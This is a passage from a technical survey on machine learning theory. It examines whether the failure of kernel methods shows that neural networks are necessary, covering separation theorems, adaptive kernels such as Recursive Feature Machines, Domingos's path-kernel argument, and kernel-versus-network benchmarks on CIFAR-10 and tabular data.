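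The polynomials come from the random initial weights. After the step, a counter computes ReLU(b − q + ζ), where b is its initial bias plus a constant, q is the number of true literals on its list, and ζ is a contribution of at most 1/16 from the initial weights. Barzilai combines neurons whose values of b are close to whole and half numbers, using the identity

Σⱼ [ReLU(j − q + ζ) − ReLU(j − ½ − q + ζ)] = ½·max(0, r − q) + (ReLU(ζ) if q ≤ r, otherwise 0),

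where j runs from 0 to r. The last term is a random feature of the original input, multiplied by the cutoff. Weighted averages of many random features can reproduce the polynomial, and coefficients that average to zero cancel the other term. The hidden step therefore provides the cutoff, while the polynomial comes from features that were present before training.

If f₁, …, f_m approximate the ANDs, then −1 + 2(f₁ + … + f_m) is close to −1 when every AND is false and at least about 1 when any AND is true. So suitable output weights of moderate size exist, and SGD finds weights nearly as good because the problem is convex. The theorem guarantees an expected error of at most ε on every input distribution. The total training time is at most exp(O(m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε))).

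### The size of the gap

Barzilai states the final result in terms of a runtime budget R. For every ε below ¼ and every sufficiently large R, there is a class that the network learns within time R but whose dimension complexity is at least R^(Ω((log R)^(1/3))). He sets m to about (log R)^(4/3), so the main part of the training exponent is (log R)^(8/9), which leaves room for the logarithmic factors. Any power of log R below 3/2 would also work for m, so the 1/3 in the final exponent could be any number below ½.

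This gap is quasi-polynomial, which is larger than any polynomial but far smaller than the exponential gap between Gaussian elimination and fixed features on parities. It also grows slowly. If we ignore constants, (log R)^(1/3) reaches 10 only when R is about 10⁴³⁴. A faster agnostic learner for ANDs might widen the gap, at least for SQ learners. Diakonikolas and colleagues report that the strongest known lower bound for general SQ learners on this problem is quasi-polynomial in n, far below the running time of their own algorithm.

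The constants in the proof make the network far too large for any real computer. The width per block is exp(C³m^(2/3)·log²(m/ε)), and one step of the proof takes C to be at least 960. For m = 2 and ε = 0.1, this gives a width with more than five billion digits, although the input has only eight bits, so a table of 256 labels would suffice. Even if the dimension complexity were a full 2^m, the training-time bound would fall below it only when m reached about 10⁴⁰. The theorem establishes how the required resources grow but provides no example of a practical advantage.

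### How close the network is to the original question

Feldman and colleagues ask in their abstract about SGD on any "benign" network. If the block network and its training count as benign, Barzilai's theorem shows that the answer is no. But the theorem does not cover the exact version of the question, which concerns a fully connected network trained with plain SGD.

This proof depends on the block structure. If every neuron received all m³ bits, its list would start with 2m³ literals, and U would need about m³/r examples. Balancing m³/r against √r gives r = m² and an exponent of m, the same as for fixed features, so the gap would disappear. Patel's learner also depends on the blocks, since running the agnostic learner on all m³ bits would take time about 2^m. The comparison with fixed features is still fair, because the sign-rank bound also covers feature maps designed with full knowledge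 of the blocks.

The noise is just as important, because the initial weights are so small that without it almost every neuron would be active on either all the examples or none of them, and the step could not produce counters for small sets. Ordinary SGD also chooses examples at random, but it does not give each neuron its own random subset of the batch. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a similar separation. As of early December 2026, no follow-up seems to have removed the noise or the block structure.

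The sign step also depends on very precise gradients. With a batch of B examples, a useful neuron's gradient entries are far smaller than 1/(8B), a precision at which the correspondence with SQ learning is known to fail. Rounding as coarsely as that correspondence requires would set these entries to zero, and even tiny random errors would change weights that should stay fixed. Patel's theorem shows that a noise-tolerant learner can also learn the class, which makes it less of a concern that the network may succeed only because of this precision.

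Training in two stages is a smaller departure from practice. Theorists often simplify training this way, and Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi also took a single step on the hidden weights before fitting the output layer. The biases matter more, because the neurons could not implement the cutoff without them. The special cases in which Zhang and colleagues confirmed the conjectured bound for networks all exclude bias terms.

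### What the lower bound says about approximation

The lower bound concerns exact representation, but it also limits approximation. By the minimax argument, if a target is not the sign of any weighted sum of the features, then on some input distribution it has zero correlation with all of them. On that distribution, no weighted sum has a lower squared, hinge or logistic loss than always outputting zero. So for every fixed map with fewer than 2^(cm) features, there is a target and a distribution on which ordinary linear training does no better than always outputting zero, while the network still reaches an error of ε.

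However, this bad distribution depends on the feature map. If the features are random, an opponent has to choose the distribution before the features are drawn, so the argument no longer applies.

Karchmer and Malach's average-case theorem would then suggest a much smaller linear model. By Patel's upper bound, the class's SQ dimension is at most about 2^(m^(2/3)). Raising this to the power 24.01 only multiplies the exponent by a constant, so most functions in the class would have an accurate random-feature approximation of size 2^(m^(2/3)), up to constants and logarithms in the exponent, which is far below 2^m. But the theorem's proof lets the features depend on the input distribution, so it does not establish this size for features drawn without knowledge of the distribution.

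If the features may depend on the inputs, Barzilai's construction gives a stronger result that holds for every target in the class. If we replace all the first-stage labels with +1, each neuron with a positive output weight becomes a counter for whatever small set of examples the noise selects, regardless of their true labels. These sets still include the ones needed for the proof, and the rest of the proof doesn't use the first-stage labels. We can therefore build the hidden layer from unlabelled inputs alone, with the same width and guarantee.

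| How the features are chosen | Number of features for this class |
|---|---|
| One fixed map for all input distributions | At least 2^(Ω(m)), even to beat the zero predictor in squared loss on every distribution |
| A random map drawn without knowledge of the distribution | At most about 2^m; whether 2^(m^(2/3)) is enough is open |
| A random map built from unlabelled inputs | About 2^(m^(2/3)) for error ε |

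With this change, the second stage counts as a kernel method under the counting argument, which allows the kernel to depend on the inputs but not on the labels. The theorem therefore separates the network from any single feature map that must work on all distributions. It does not separate the network from kernels that adapt to unlabelled data, or show that learning this class requires features that depend on the labels.

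## Whether kernel failure makes neural networks necessary

The argument that neural networks are necessary because kernel methods fail has four premises:

1. No kernel method learns a certain class of functions efficiently.
2. A neural network trained by gradient descent does.
3. No other kind of learner does.
4. The tasks people care about resemble that class.

Separation theorems prove the first two premises for particular classes, with restrictions on the loss, the training procedure and often the input distribution. The third premise is false for most of the classes in this literature, and no separation theorem addresses it, because each theorem compares only two kinds of learner. The fourth is a question about real data.

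### Learners that are neither kernels nor networks

Gaussian elimination learns parities from clean labels on every input distribution, including the biased ones on which networks succeed. For 100 bits, about 7,400 examples are enough to ensure, with 99% probability, that every parity that fits them all has an error below 1%. With noisy labels, a learner on biased inputs can still use the average product of each bit with the label, because random noise only shrinks that average.

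Other classes also have learners of their own:

| Class on which a network beats kernels | Learner that is neither |
|---|---|
| Sparse parities with biased inputs | Average each bit times the label and keep the k largest |
| "Leaky" parities, whose inputs reveal the relevant bits | Average the inputs |
| A single ReLU neuron | Isotonic regression |
| The difference of two tenth powers | Matrix sensing |
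| An OR of ANDs on separate blocks | Boosting with statistical queries |

Another case is a polynomial that depends on a few directions of a Gaussian input. The network of Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi finds these directions through H, the average of the target's matrix of second derivatives. A statistician can estimate H without a network by averaging y(xxᵀ − I) over the examples, then keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value and fit a polynomial in those directions.

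Theorists keep finding such rivals because proving that gradient descent learns a class usually requires identifying the signal in the gradient that reveals the hidden structure, and anyone who knows that signal can compute it without a network. The best candidate for satisfying the third premise is the class of deep quadratic targets with many neurons per layer. Allen-Zhu and Li knew of no other simple and efficient method for learning this class, but nobody has proved that none exists.

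### One procedure for many classes

A defender of the third premise can reply that every learner in the table exploits the structure of one class, whereas gradient descent on a network is a single procedure that learns all the classes. This is a fair description of how people use networks, but it fits the theorems less well, because their networks are also tailored to their classes. The network of Malach and colleagues contains a module that computes parities, and Barzilai builds the blocks into the architecture. The algorithm for deep quadratic targets must be given the coefficient of each layer or search for it.

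A universality theorem seems to give the reply more support. Abbe and Sandon (2020) prove in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that if some algorithm solves a learning problem in polynomial time from polynomially many examples, then SGD with one example per step, on a suitable network of polynomial size, reaches the same accuracy up to a vanishing amount. The initial weights do not depend on the target, and one set can serve every problem that is solvable with at most nᶜ examples and nᶜ time per example, where n is the input length and c is any constant chosen in advance.

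The network does this by simulating the other algorithm. Its initial weights encode a memory and a circuit, and the gradient updates store information from the examples and advance the computation. So whatever this network learns, some other algorithm could already learn. The theorem shows that networks are sufficient, whereas the third premise requires that they be necessary. It also shows that "gradient descent on a network" is not a single procedure until the network is specified, because the choice of initial weights can contain an entire learning algorithm. Abbe and Sandon see no obvious practical reason to replace a general learning algorithm with its simulation by SGD.

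They also prove that universality fails for full gradient descent with a little noise. If the noise added to each update has variance at least 2^(−n/10), and the learning rate and gradients are not extremely large, no network of polynomial size learns parities of n bits in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps. Each example gives an equation about the hidden set of bits, but averaging over many examples destroys that information.

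*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that what gradient descent can learn depends on the precision of its gradients. Even gradient descent that uses all m training examples at every step can simulate any learner if its gradients are accurate to within 1/(8m). With coarse gradients and large batches, some statistical query algorithm can learn anything that SGD can. That algorithm may only be the network's training in another form, so the third premise is unclear unless its defender says which algorithms count as different from training a network.

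The claim still fails when restricted to ordinary networks. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) uses a symmetry of standard training. If a fully connected network starts from independent Gaussian weights, flipping the signs of some input coordinates throughout the data does not change how well SGD learns. A network that learns f(x) must therefore learn every sign-flipped copy of f equally well, even without being given the flipped signs.

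They apply this to one simple function, the sum of d bits valued ±1, modulo 8, observed with Gaussian noise. Write each input bit as 1 − 2aᵢ and each flip as 1 − 2bᵢ, where aᵢ and bᵢ are 0 or 1. The flipped sum is then

d − 2|a| − 2|b| + 4⟨a, b⟩,

where |a| and |b| count the ones. Modulo 8, the last term is 0 or 4 according to the parity of the bits of a that b selects. The learner knows |a|, and 2|b| can take only four values modulo 8, so learning the flipped copies amounts to learning unknown parities from noisy labels. If that problem is as hard as cryptographers assume, the network cannot learn even the unflipped sum in polynomial time.

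A kernel method can learn any function of the sum of d ±1 bits, because d + 1 fixed features, one for each possible number of +1 bits, are enough to represent all such functions. An ordinary fully connected network fails on this class.

Abbe and Boix-Adserà also determine when such networks can learn anything at all on uniform bits by noisy gradient descent. The target must have an appreciable correlation with some product of a few bits, or of all but a few. There are only polynomially many such products, so a kernel with all of them as features also does better than the zero predictor. Networks and kernels can therefore begin to learn the same functions on uniform bits, but they differ in how much they improve after that.

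### Kernels that adapt to the labels

Some learners are as generic as a network and still use kernels. The lower bounds assume that the kernel K stays the same for every target, so a method that adjusts K with the labels falls outside them. The best-known example is the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* and published in *Science* in 2024. It starts from a Laplace kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−γD), where D² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z) and M is a matrix that determines how much each direction contributes to the distance. M is initially the identity, so all directions count equally. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

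1. Fit a predictor f to the labels by ordinary kernel regression.
2. Compute the gradient of f with respect to the input at every training point, multiply each gradient by its own transpose, and average the resulting matrices. This is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.
3. Replace M with the AGOP, so that directions in which f changes quickly count for more.

Suppose the first fit is exactly f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂, with any number of irrelevant coordinates. The gradient is (3, 1, 0, …, 0) everywhere, so D² becomes (3Δ₁ + Δ₂)², where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the two inputs in the first two coordinates. In the next round, the kernel treats two inputs as identical whenever f has the same value at both.

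Radhakrishnan and colleagues illustrate the effect with 553 images of trucks and airplanes, each with a small star in one corner whose color indicates the class. The RFM fitted the training images perfectly from the first round, but its test accuracy was 55.8%. Further rounds concentrated M on the star's pixels, and test accuracy rose to 100%. Neural networks sometimes show the same delayed jump, known as grokking. *Emergence in Non-Neural Models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2025) reproduced it on modular arithmetic using the AGOP and no neural network.

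A simplified version of the method can also learn the staircase functions that theorists have used to separate networks from kernels. In *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions*, Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2025) keep one weight per coordinate, equal to the average squared derivative of f plus a small constant, and draw fresh examples in every round. They prove that slightly more than d^(leap − ½) examples per round are enough on uniform bits, with a constant number of rounds. For functions of six bits, this compares with the earlier figures as follows:

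| Target | Fixed kernel | Reweighted kernel | Online SGD on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | d⁶ | d^5.5 | d⁵ |
| x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | d⁶ | d^2.5 | d² |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆ | d⁶ | d^0.5 | d |

On the staircase, the reweighted kernel needs fewer examples than the network, but it needs more on the other two. It learns the staircase in the same way as a network. The first fit is inaccurate but sensitive to x₁, so reweighting stretches that coordinate. The term x₁x₂ then contains only one coordinate that the kernel has not yet stretched, x₂.

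Zhu and colleagues tested this on 500-bit inputs with the target x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ and a little label noise. After the first fit, only the weights on x₁ and x₂ stood out, but within ten rounds of about 270 examples, those on x₃ and x₄ did too. The method reached a lower test error than fully connected networks of two to six layers, even with the best of several widths, batch sizes and learning rates chosen for the networks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that neither feature learning nor hierarchical learning is unique to neural networks. Their theorems, like most theorems about networks, assume Gaussian inputs or uniform bits.

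Similar results hold for targets that depend on a few directions instead of a few coordinates. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the AGOP of the first kernel fit can identify the relevant directions, even when that fit captures only the low-degree part of the target. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (2024) analyzes the version with linear predictors, which also outperformed deep linear networks at filling in missing entries of low-rank matrices. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* that, with noisy labels and n examples in d dimensions, the learned feature matrix stays within about √(d/n) of its infinite-data counterpart at every round.

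Radhakrishnan and colleagues also conjecture that networks learn features by the same mechanism. Specifically, for a layer with weight matrix W, they conjecture that WᵀW is proportional to the network's AGOP with respect to that layer's input. Across 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two was above 0.85. Their proofs cover only restricted cases, such as training one layer at a time. In *FACT*, Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, who include one of the RFM's inventors, call the conjecture "an educated guess" without a theoretical basis. The RFM's results don't depend on the conjecture. The RFM is more clearly limited by learning only a linear transformation of the input, which corresponds to a network's first layer.

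### Where one set of directions is not enough

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, August 2026) uses this limitation in a theorem that compares two-layer networks with the RFM on clustered data. Each input belongs to one of K clusters. Its first K coordinates contain a single 1 that identifies the cluster, and the other K are standard Gaussian. In cluster c, the label is g(x_(K+c)), for a fixed function g that is bounded, continuous and not constant, such as a sine. The label therefore depends on only one Gaussian coordinate within each cluster, but on all K of them across the clusters.

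The average gradient outer product (AGOP) fails here because each Gaussian coordinate affects the label in only one of the K clusters, so the average gives all K Gaussian coordinates the same weight. Reweighting can separate them from the cluster coordinates, but it cannot give one Gaussian coordinate more weight than another. A neuron can combine a cluster coordinate with a Gaussian one and respond to the Gaussian coordinate only in the cluster where it affects the label.

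The theorem states that, given on the order of K⁷ examples, the error of the best-fitting two-layer ReLU network of suitable width and weight size tends to zero as K grows. With any polynomial number of examples, the errors of a rotation-invariant kernel and the RFM each stay above a positive constant, even if the RFM receives the exact AGOP of the true target.

The positive half does not cover gradient descent, because it assumes that the learner finds the network with the lowest training error. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues note that finding this network is NP-hard even with two hidden units. A companion theorem analyses gradient descent on a related distribution and shows that each neuron turns towards a single cluster early in training, but it gives no bound on the final error. The result is therefore a separation in the number of examples, and the second premise of the argument remains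 unproved for this class.

The negative half depends on rotation invariance. A fixed kernel whose features multiply one cluster coordinate by a simple function of one Gaussian coordinate can learn this target from polynomially many examples, because it needs only a constant times K² features for a given accuracy. This kernel would no longer work if each cluster had its own unknown direction instead of a coordinate axis, and the lower bound would be much harder to avoid. When K perpendicular directions span the K-dimensional space, the exact AGOP is the same however the directions are assigned to clusters. It then contains no information about the individual targets, and the counting argument applies to any initial kernel.

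The bound also concerns an RFM that uses one matrix M for all inputs. A learner could instead split the examples by cluster, which is trivial given the first K coordinates, and fit a separate RFM in each. Abedsoltan and colleagues tried this in experiments with 40-dimensional inputs, up to 50 well-separated clusters and between 20,000 and 500,000 examples. With one or two clusters, a single RFM did about as well as the networks. With more clusters, its accuracy fell below theirs, towards that of an ordinary Laplace kernel. But separate RFMs given the true clusters did better than the networks, though the networks approached their accuracy.

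The networks received no cluster labels, so this comparison favors the separate RFMs. But the clusters were well separated, so a standard clustering algorithm would probably have found most of them from the inputs alone. The experiments did not test clustering the inputs first and then fitting separate RFMs, which would need no neural network. They show that the networks learned the clusters without labels. With 50 clusters, 22% of the active ReLU neurons each aligned with a single cluster, and nearly all of these responded mainly to inputs from that cluster.

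### Whether every trained network is a kernel machine

The first two premises would contradict each other if trained networks were kernel methods, as Domingos seems to claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). His short derivation holds for any differentiable model f(x; θ).

With very small steps, gradient descent moves the weights continuously, at a rate dθ/dt equal to minus the gradient of the loss. Let ℓᵢ(t) be the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output on training example i at time t. By the chain rule, the output at any input x changes at the rate

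df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ(t)·K_t(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾),

where K_t(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ(t)), ∇f(x′; θ(t))⟩ is the tangent kernel at the current weights. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

f(x; final) = f(x; initial) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ(t)·K_t(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾) dt.

Domingos defines the path kernel K(x, x′) as the integral of K_t(x, x′) over training. He then writes each term of the sum as aᵢK(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾), where −aᵢ is the average of ℓᵢ(t) weighted by K_t(x, x⁽ⁱ⁾). The result looks like a kernel predictor.

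It differs from a kernel machine in two ways. The first, which Domingos acknowledges, is that the coefficients aᵢ depend on the query point x. The form therefore means very little, because almost any function f can be written this way by setting a₁ to f(x)/K(x, x⁽¹⁾) and all the other coefficients to zero.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) fixed this in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, and also removed the assumption of very small steps. In general, they obtained a sum of kernel machines, one for each training step, whose coefficients do not depend on x. The sum reduces to a single kernel machine if the derivatives ℓᵢ stay constant during training. They do for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, if we take the model's outputs to be its predicted log probabilities.

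The second difference remains after this repair, and it is the one that matters for the lower bounds. The path kernel depends on the weights' path through training, and the path depends on the labels. A small linear network shows how. Let f(x) = a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with a = 1 and both w's zero at the start. Its tangent kernel is

K_t(x, x′) = a²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′) + (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)(w₁x₁′ + w₂x₂′),

which initially treats the two coordinates alike. Train it with squared loss on the four inputs (±1, ±1). If the label is x₁, w₂ stays at zero, and the difference a² − w₁² keeps its initial value of 1. Training ends when aw₁ = 1, so a² is about 1.62 and w₁² about 0.62, and the final tangent kernel is 2.24x₁x₁′ + 1.62x₂x₂′. If the label is x₂, the two coefficients trade places. The path kernel, which adds up the tangent kernels along the way, also favors whichever coordinate determines the label.

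The counting argument requires the functions K(x, x⁽¹⁾), …, K(x, x⁽ᴺ⁾) to be the same for every target, but with a path kernel they change with the target. Domingos's theorem is therefore consistent with the lower bounds. Under the theorem, the network is a fixed-kernel method only in the lazy regime, where the tangent kernel barely changes.

The theorem also does not offer a way to replace networks, since computing the path kernel requires training the network first. Domingos argues that his result casts doubt on whether deep learning discovers representations, because its features are gradients of a predefined function. But training evaluates those gradients at weights that depend partly on the labels. He also writes that gradient descent selects features for use in the kernel, which other theorists call feature learning.

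### Three different conclusions

Writers sometimes infer from the insufficiency of fixed features that features must depend on the labels, and then that neural networks are needed. The lower bounds establish that fixed features are insufficient for particular classes.

The second follows when the bound holds on a single, known input distribution, as it does for parities with biased bits and for low-dimensional polynomials of Gaussian inputs. It does not follow for the block class of 2026, where features built from unlabelled inputs are enough. Even where it follows, it requires only that an efficient learner use the labels for more than fitting coefficients to a modest list of features, which Gaussian elimination, boosting and the RFM all do.

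The third would require a class that ordinary networks learn by gradient descent but that adaptive kernels, boosting and direct estimates of the hidden structure all fail to learn. One adaptive kernel method fails on the clustered data of 2026, but a version that first separates the clusters does not. The deep quadratic targets are more promising because their lower-layer features improve only with help from the layers above, whereas the RFM adjusts only its input. However, nobody has yet proved a lower bound for adaptive kernels on these targets.

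## Whether the gap appears on real data

The fourth premise of the necessity argument is that the tasks people care about resemble the function classes on which kernels fail. The theorems cannot establish this, because their target functions are mathematical constructions. The evidence comes from experiments that train kernels and networks on the same real data.

### The gap in 2019

Much of the early debate concerned CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. Allen-Zhu and Li opened their 2019 paper with three test accuracies: 96% for a ResNet, 77% for an NTK and 85% for a random-features kernel. By analogy with their target function, the base signal might correspond to the 85% of images that the random-features kernel classified correctly, and the composite signal to the further 11% that the network classified correctly.

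Within a year the best fixed kernel reached almost 90%, and by 2023 the record was 91.2%. Fixed kernels could therefore achieve more than half of the extra 11%.

### Better kernels for images

Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*, built a kernel from the operations of a convolutional network. For each pair of images, it starts with the inner products between the colours of every pixel in one and every pixel in the other. One operation adds up these similarities over matching 3 × 3 neighbourhoods, another applies a fixed nonlinear formula, and a third averages over 2 × 2 blocks. Repeating these operations produces a single number for the pair, without using the labels.

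A Gaussian kernel on whole images reached 57.4% on CIFAR-10, while the new kernel reached 88.2%. The choice of fixed kernel therefore made a difference of about 31 points, far more than the difference that remained between the best kernel and a network. Adding a mirror image of every training example raised the kernel to 89.8%. (About 0.3 points came from a correction whose strength the researchers chose by its test accuracy.)

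The remaining gap depends on how much data augmentation the network uses. A network with the same layers reached 91.2% on the original images, 93.4% with mirror images added, and 96.0% with random crops and masked patches added too. Augmentation requires almost no extra computation for a network, but a kernel method has to treat every altered copy as a new example, and the number of kernel values grows with the square of the number of examples. The largest kernel matrices that Shankar and colleagues studied already took about 1,000 GPU hours.

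In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues spread the computation over many machines and expanded the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold, to a million images. They estimate that computing a kernel of this type for all of CIFAR-10 takes around 300 GPU hours. At the same speed, a million images would take roughly 80,000 GPU hours.

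| Fixed kernel | Training images for the kernel | Kernel accuracy | Accuracy of a similar network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 2020 | 50,000 | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| Convolutional, 2020 | 100,000, with mirror images | 89.8% | 93.4% |
| Convolutional, 2023 | 1,000,000, with random alterations | 91.2% | 96.0% |

Augmentation explains only part of the difference. With a million images, the kernel's error rate was still 8.8%, compared with 4.0% for the network.

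The gap also varies between networks. When Adlam and colleagues trained their kernel on 1.6 million artificial images from a generative model of CIFAR-10, it classified 89.5% of new artificial images correctly, compared with 89.4% for an 18-layer ResNet. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7% without augmentation. Published results for two networks, also without augmentation, were 43.1% and 45.4%.

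### Separating feature learning from other causes

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared three architectures with their corresponding kernels on CIFAR-10, changing one training choice at a time. Without data augmentation, the kernels were more accurate than fully connected networks. Averaging the predictions of several networks removed this difference, which suggests that the randomness of their initial weights had made the individual networks less accurate. Convolutional networks that average over all image positions before the output were more accurate than their kernels.

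The third architecture was a convolutional network without this averaging, and whether it beat its kernel depended on how the researchers trained it. With small step sizes and no weight penalty, the network did worse than its kernel. A weight penalty combined with early stopping raised its accuracy by 10 to 15 points, which put it ahead. Both the penalty and large step sizes move a wide network away from its NTK, so this result fits the view that networks gain by leaving the lazy regime. But they also regularise the network, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

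Augmentation reversed the result for fully connected networks. Lee and colleagues' best kernel with augmented data reached 62.4% accuracy, while a network trained with augmentation, a large learning rate and a weight penalty reached 69.4%. Adlam's group later raised the kernel's accuracy to 69.9%, but only by training it on two million artificial images.

Numerical problems can also make fixed features look worse than they are. Lee's group trained the first-order approximation of a convolutional network by gradient descent. After more than ten million steps, it still misclassified over 10% of its training images, and its test accuracy was about 70%. The exact infinite-width kernel for the same architecture reached 83% with suitable preprocessing. The approximation did poorly because training converged slowly, as some directions in the feature space were about a thousand times harder to fit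 than in the other architectures.

Preprocessing also affects the measured gap. In experiments by Shankar's group, leaving out a step that evens out the correlations between pixels reduced a five-layer kernel's accuracy from 85.8% to 77.7%, while the matching network lost only two points. A comparison without this step could therefore overstate the networks' advantage by several points. Shankar's group left open whether the remaining gap is a fundamental limit of kernels or an engineering problem.

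### Small datasets, molecules and tables

Kernels do best where data are scarce or where people know less about which architecture to use. On small samples of CIFAR-10, a convolutional kernel from Shankar's group beat a plain network with the same layers by a wide margin. The network beat the kernel once the group added batch normalisation, which rescales a network's activations during training, so the kernel probably led because the plain network was hard to train.

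On a benchmark of protein variants, Adlam's group beat the best earlier results on three of six tests and fell slightly short on the other three. On a collection of about 400,000 molecules, their kernel had an average precision of 0.265, against 0.202 and 0.227 for two comparable graph networks and 0.301 for the best specialised network.

Tuning can change the results on small tables. Earlier work had reported that the NTK outperformed the Gaussian kernel and several other methods on 90 tables of at most 5,000 rows. Shankar's group repeated the comparison but chose each method's settings by averaging over four validation sets instead of using one. Average accuracy was then 83.4% for the Gaussian kernel and 83.2% for the NTK.

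On larger tables, the best kernels adapt to the labels. *xRFM* (Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) extends the Recursive Feature Machine, which reweights input directions by how strongly its current predictor depends on them. xRFM splits the data at the median along the direction that matters most for prediction. It repeats this until no group has more than about 60,000 rows, then fits a separate Recursive Feature Machine in each group.

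The splits let xRFM learn different features in different regions, which addresses the weakness that the clustered data of 2026 exposed. In one demonstration, the label depended on three coordinates when x₀ was positive and on three others otherwise. A single Recursive Feature Machine marked all seven coordinates as relevant, while xRFM split on x₀ and found the right three on each side.

On 100 regression tasks from the TALENT benchmark, xRFM had the lowest overall error among 32 methods. The others included tuned neural networks, a pretrained transformer for tabular data, and gradient-boosted decision trees, the usual choice for such data. On 200 classification tasks, xRFM ranked third. On 17 larger datasets, with 70,000 to 500,000 rows each, it ranked first on regression and second on classification.

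xRFM was significantly better than ordinary kernel regression, which is evidence that adapting to the labels helps on real tables. It isn't a clean measurement of that benefit, since xRFM also beat the original Recursive Feature Machine and draws on a wider choice of kernels. Still, for tabular regression the results count directly against the claim that learning good features requires a neural network.

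### How fast the error falls with more data

A comparison at one sample size may not hold at another. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how test error falls as the number of examples n grows. The task was to tell dogs from horses in artificial images like those of CIFAR-10. In each case the error was roughly proportional to n^(−β), so a larger β means that the error falls faster.

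| Learner | Exponent β | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.307 | About 10 times |
| NTK of the infinitely wide network | 0.213 | About 26 times |
| NTK of the actual network at its initial weights | 0.185 | About 42 times |

The network kept its advantage with different widths, learning rates and stopping rules. For example, its exponent was 0.276 with a quarter of the usual width and 0.279 with sixteen times that width. At a fixed number of examples, very wide networks became less accurate and approached the NTK, as the theory of lazy training predicts.

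Vyas and colleagues also computed the tangent kernel of a trained network. This kernel improved as the network trained on more data. But when they took the kernel after a fixed number of training examples and fitted it to larger samples, it still improved more slowly than the network. So the useful features did not all form early in training.

If these power laws continued, the NTK would need about n^1.44 examples to match a network with n examples, ignoring constants. This gap is polynomial and small compared with those in the theorems. The kernel's error falls steadily here, whereas on a sparse parity it stays near that of the zero predictor until the sample is enormous. The dog and horse images therefore look more like a mixture of many components, some much harder for the kernel than others, than like one hard parity. Vyas's group compared each network only with its own NTK and warned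 that a better kernel may exist. Adlam's group found that the exponent rose as they moved from fully connected to more elaborate convolutional kernels.

### Which parts of a real target kernels learn late

For rotation-invariant kernels, we can identify which components of the target are learned late. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, start from a known property of kernel regression. Each pair of a kernel and an input distribution has an associated list of orthogonal functions, each with a positive number called its eigenvalue. Kernel regression learns the components of the target along these functions in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

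Finding the list normally requires computing the whole kernel matrix. Karkada and colleagues propose a formula instead. They take the principal directions of the inputs, where direction i has variance γᵢ, and build Hermite polynomials in the coordinates along them. A polynomial with degree aᵢ in direction i and total degree k has an eigenvalue of approximately

c_k · γ₁^(a₁) · γ₂^(a₂) · …,

where c_k depends on the kernel and normally falls quickly with k. They prove the formula in limiting cases for Gaussian inputs and find that it holds well for several sets of real images.

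Suppose the variance, in units of the Gaussian kernel's squared width, is 0.1 in the first direction and 0.001 in the hundredth. Up to a common factor, the eigenvalue is 0.1 for the linear function of the first coordinate, 0.01 for the quadratic, and 0.001 for both the cubic and the linear function of the hundredth coordinate. On the same scale, a product of ten coordinates that each have variance 0.001 has an eigenvalue of 10⁻³⁰. The kernel therefore learns a function late if the function depends on fine, low-variance details of the image or on many coordinates jointly.

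This refines the result of Ghorbani and colleagues, in which only the degree matters because all directions have the same variance. Most of the variance of real images lies in a few directions, so a kernel can learn quite complicated functions of those directions before it learns simple functions of the others.

Karkada's group predicts a learning curve by measuring the covariance of the inputs and estimating how much of the target lies along each polynomial. The predictions agreed well with experiments on CIFAR-like images, house numbers and ImageNet photographs, for both artificial targets and real labels. The fit was worse for tabular data and handwritten digits, whose inputs are less like Gaussian vectors.

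They also trained three-layer networks in the feature-learning regime on one polynomial at a time. The order of difficulty was the same as for a fixed kernel, but training time grew only like one over the square root of the eigenvalue. A component with an eigenvalue 10,000 times smaller took about 100 times as long to learn, whereas gradient descent with a fixed kernel would take 10,000 times as long.

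One could use the formula to test the fourth premise for rotation-invariant kernels by measuring how much of a real label lies in components that the kernel would need an impractically large sample to learn. But the labels of a finite dataset give little information about the finest components. The formula also does not cover the convolutional kernels that did best on images, because these kernels treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones.

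### Why a benchmark cannot contain a proof

The general lower bounds do not apply to a benchmark, because a benchmark has only one set of labels, and for any single target there is a kernel that can fit it. Treating each category as a separate target does not help much, because CIFAR-10 then has only ten targets and ImageNet 1,000, and the counting argument rules out nothing once the learner has that many examples.

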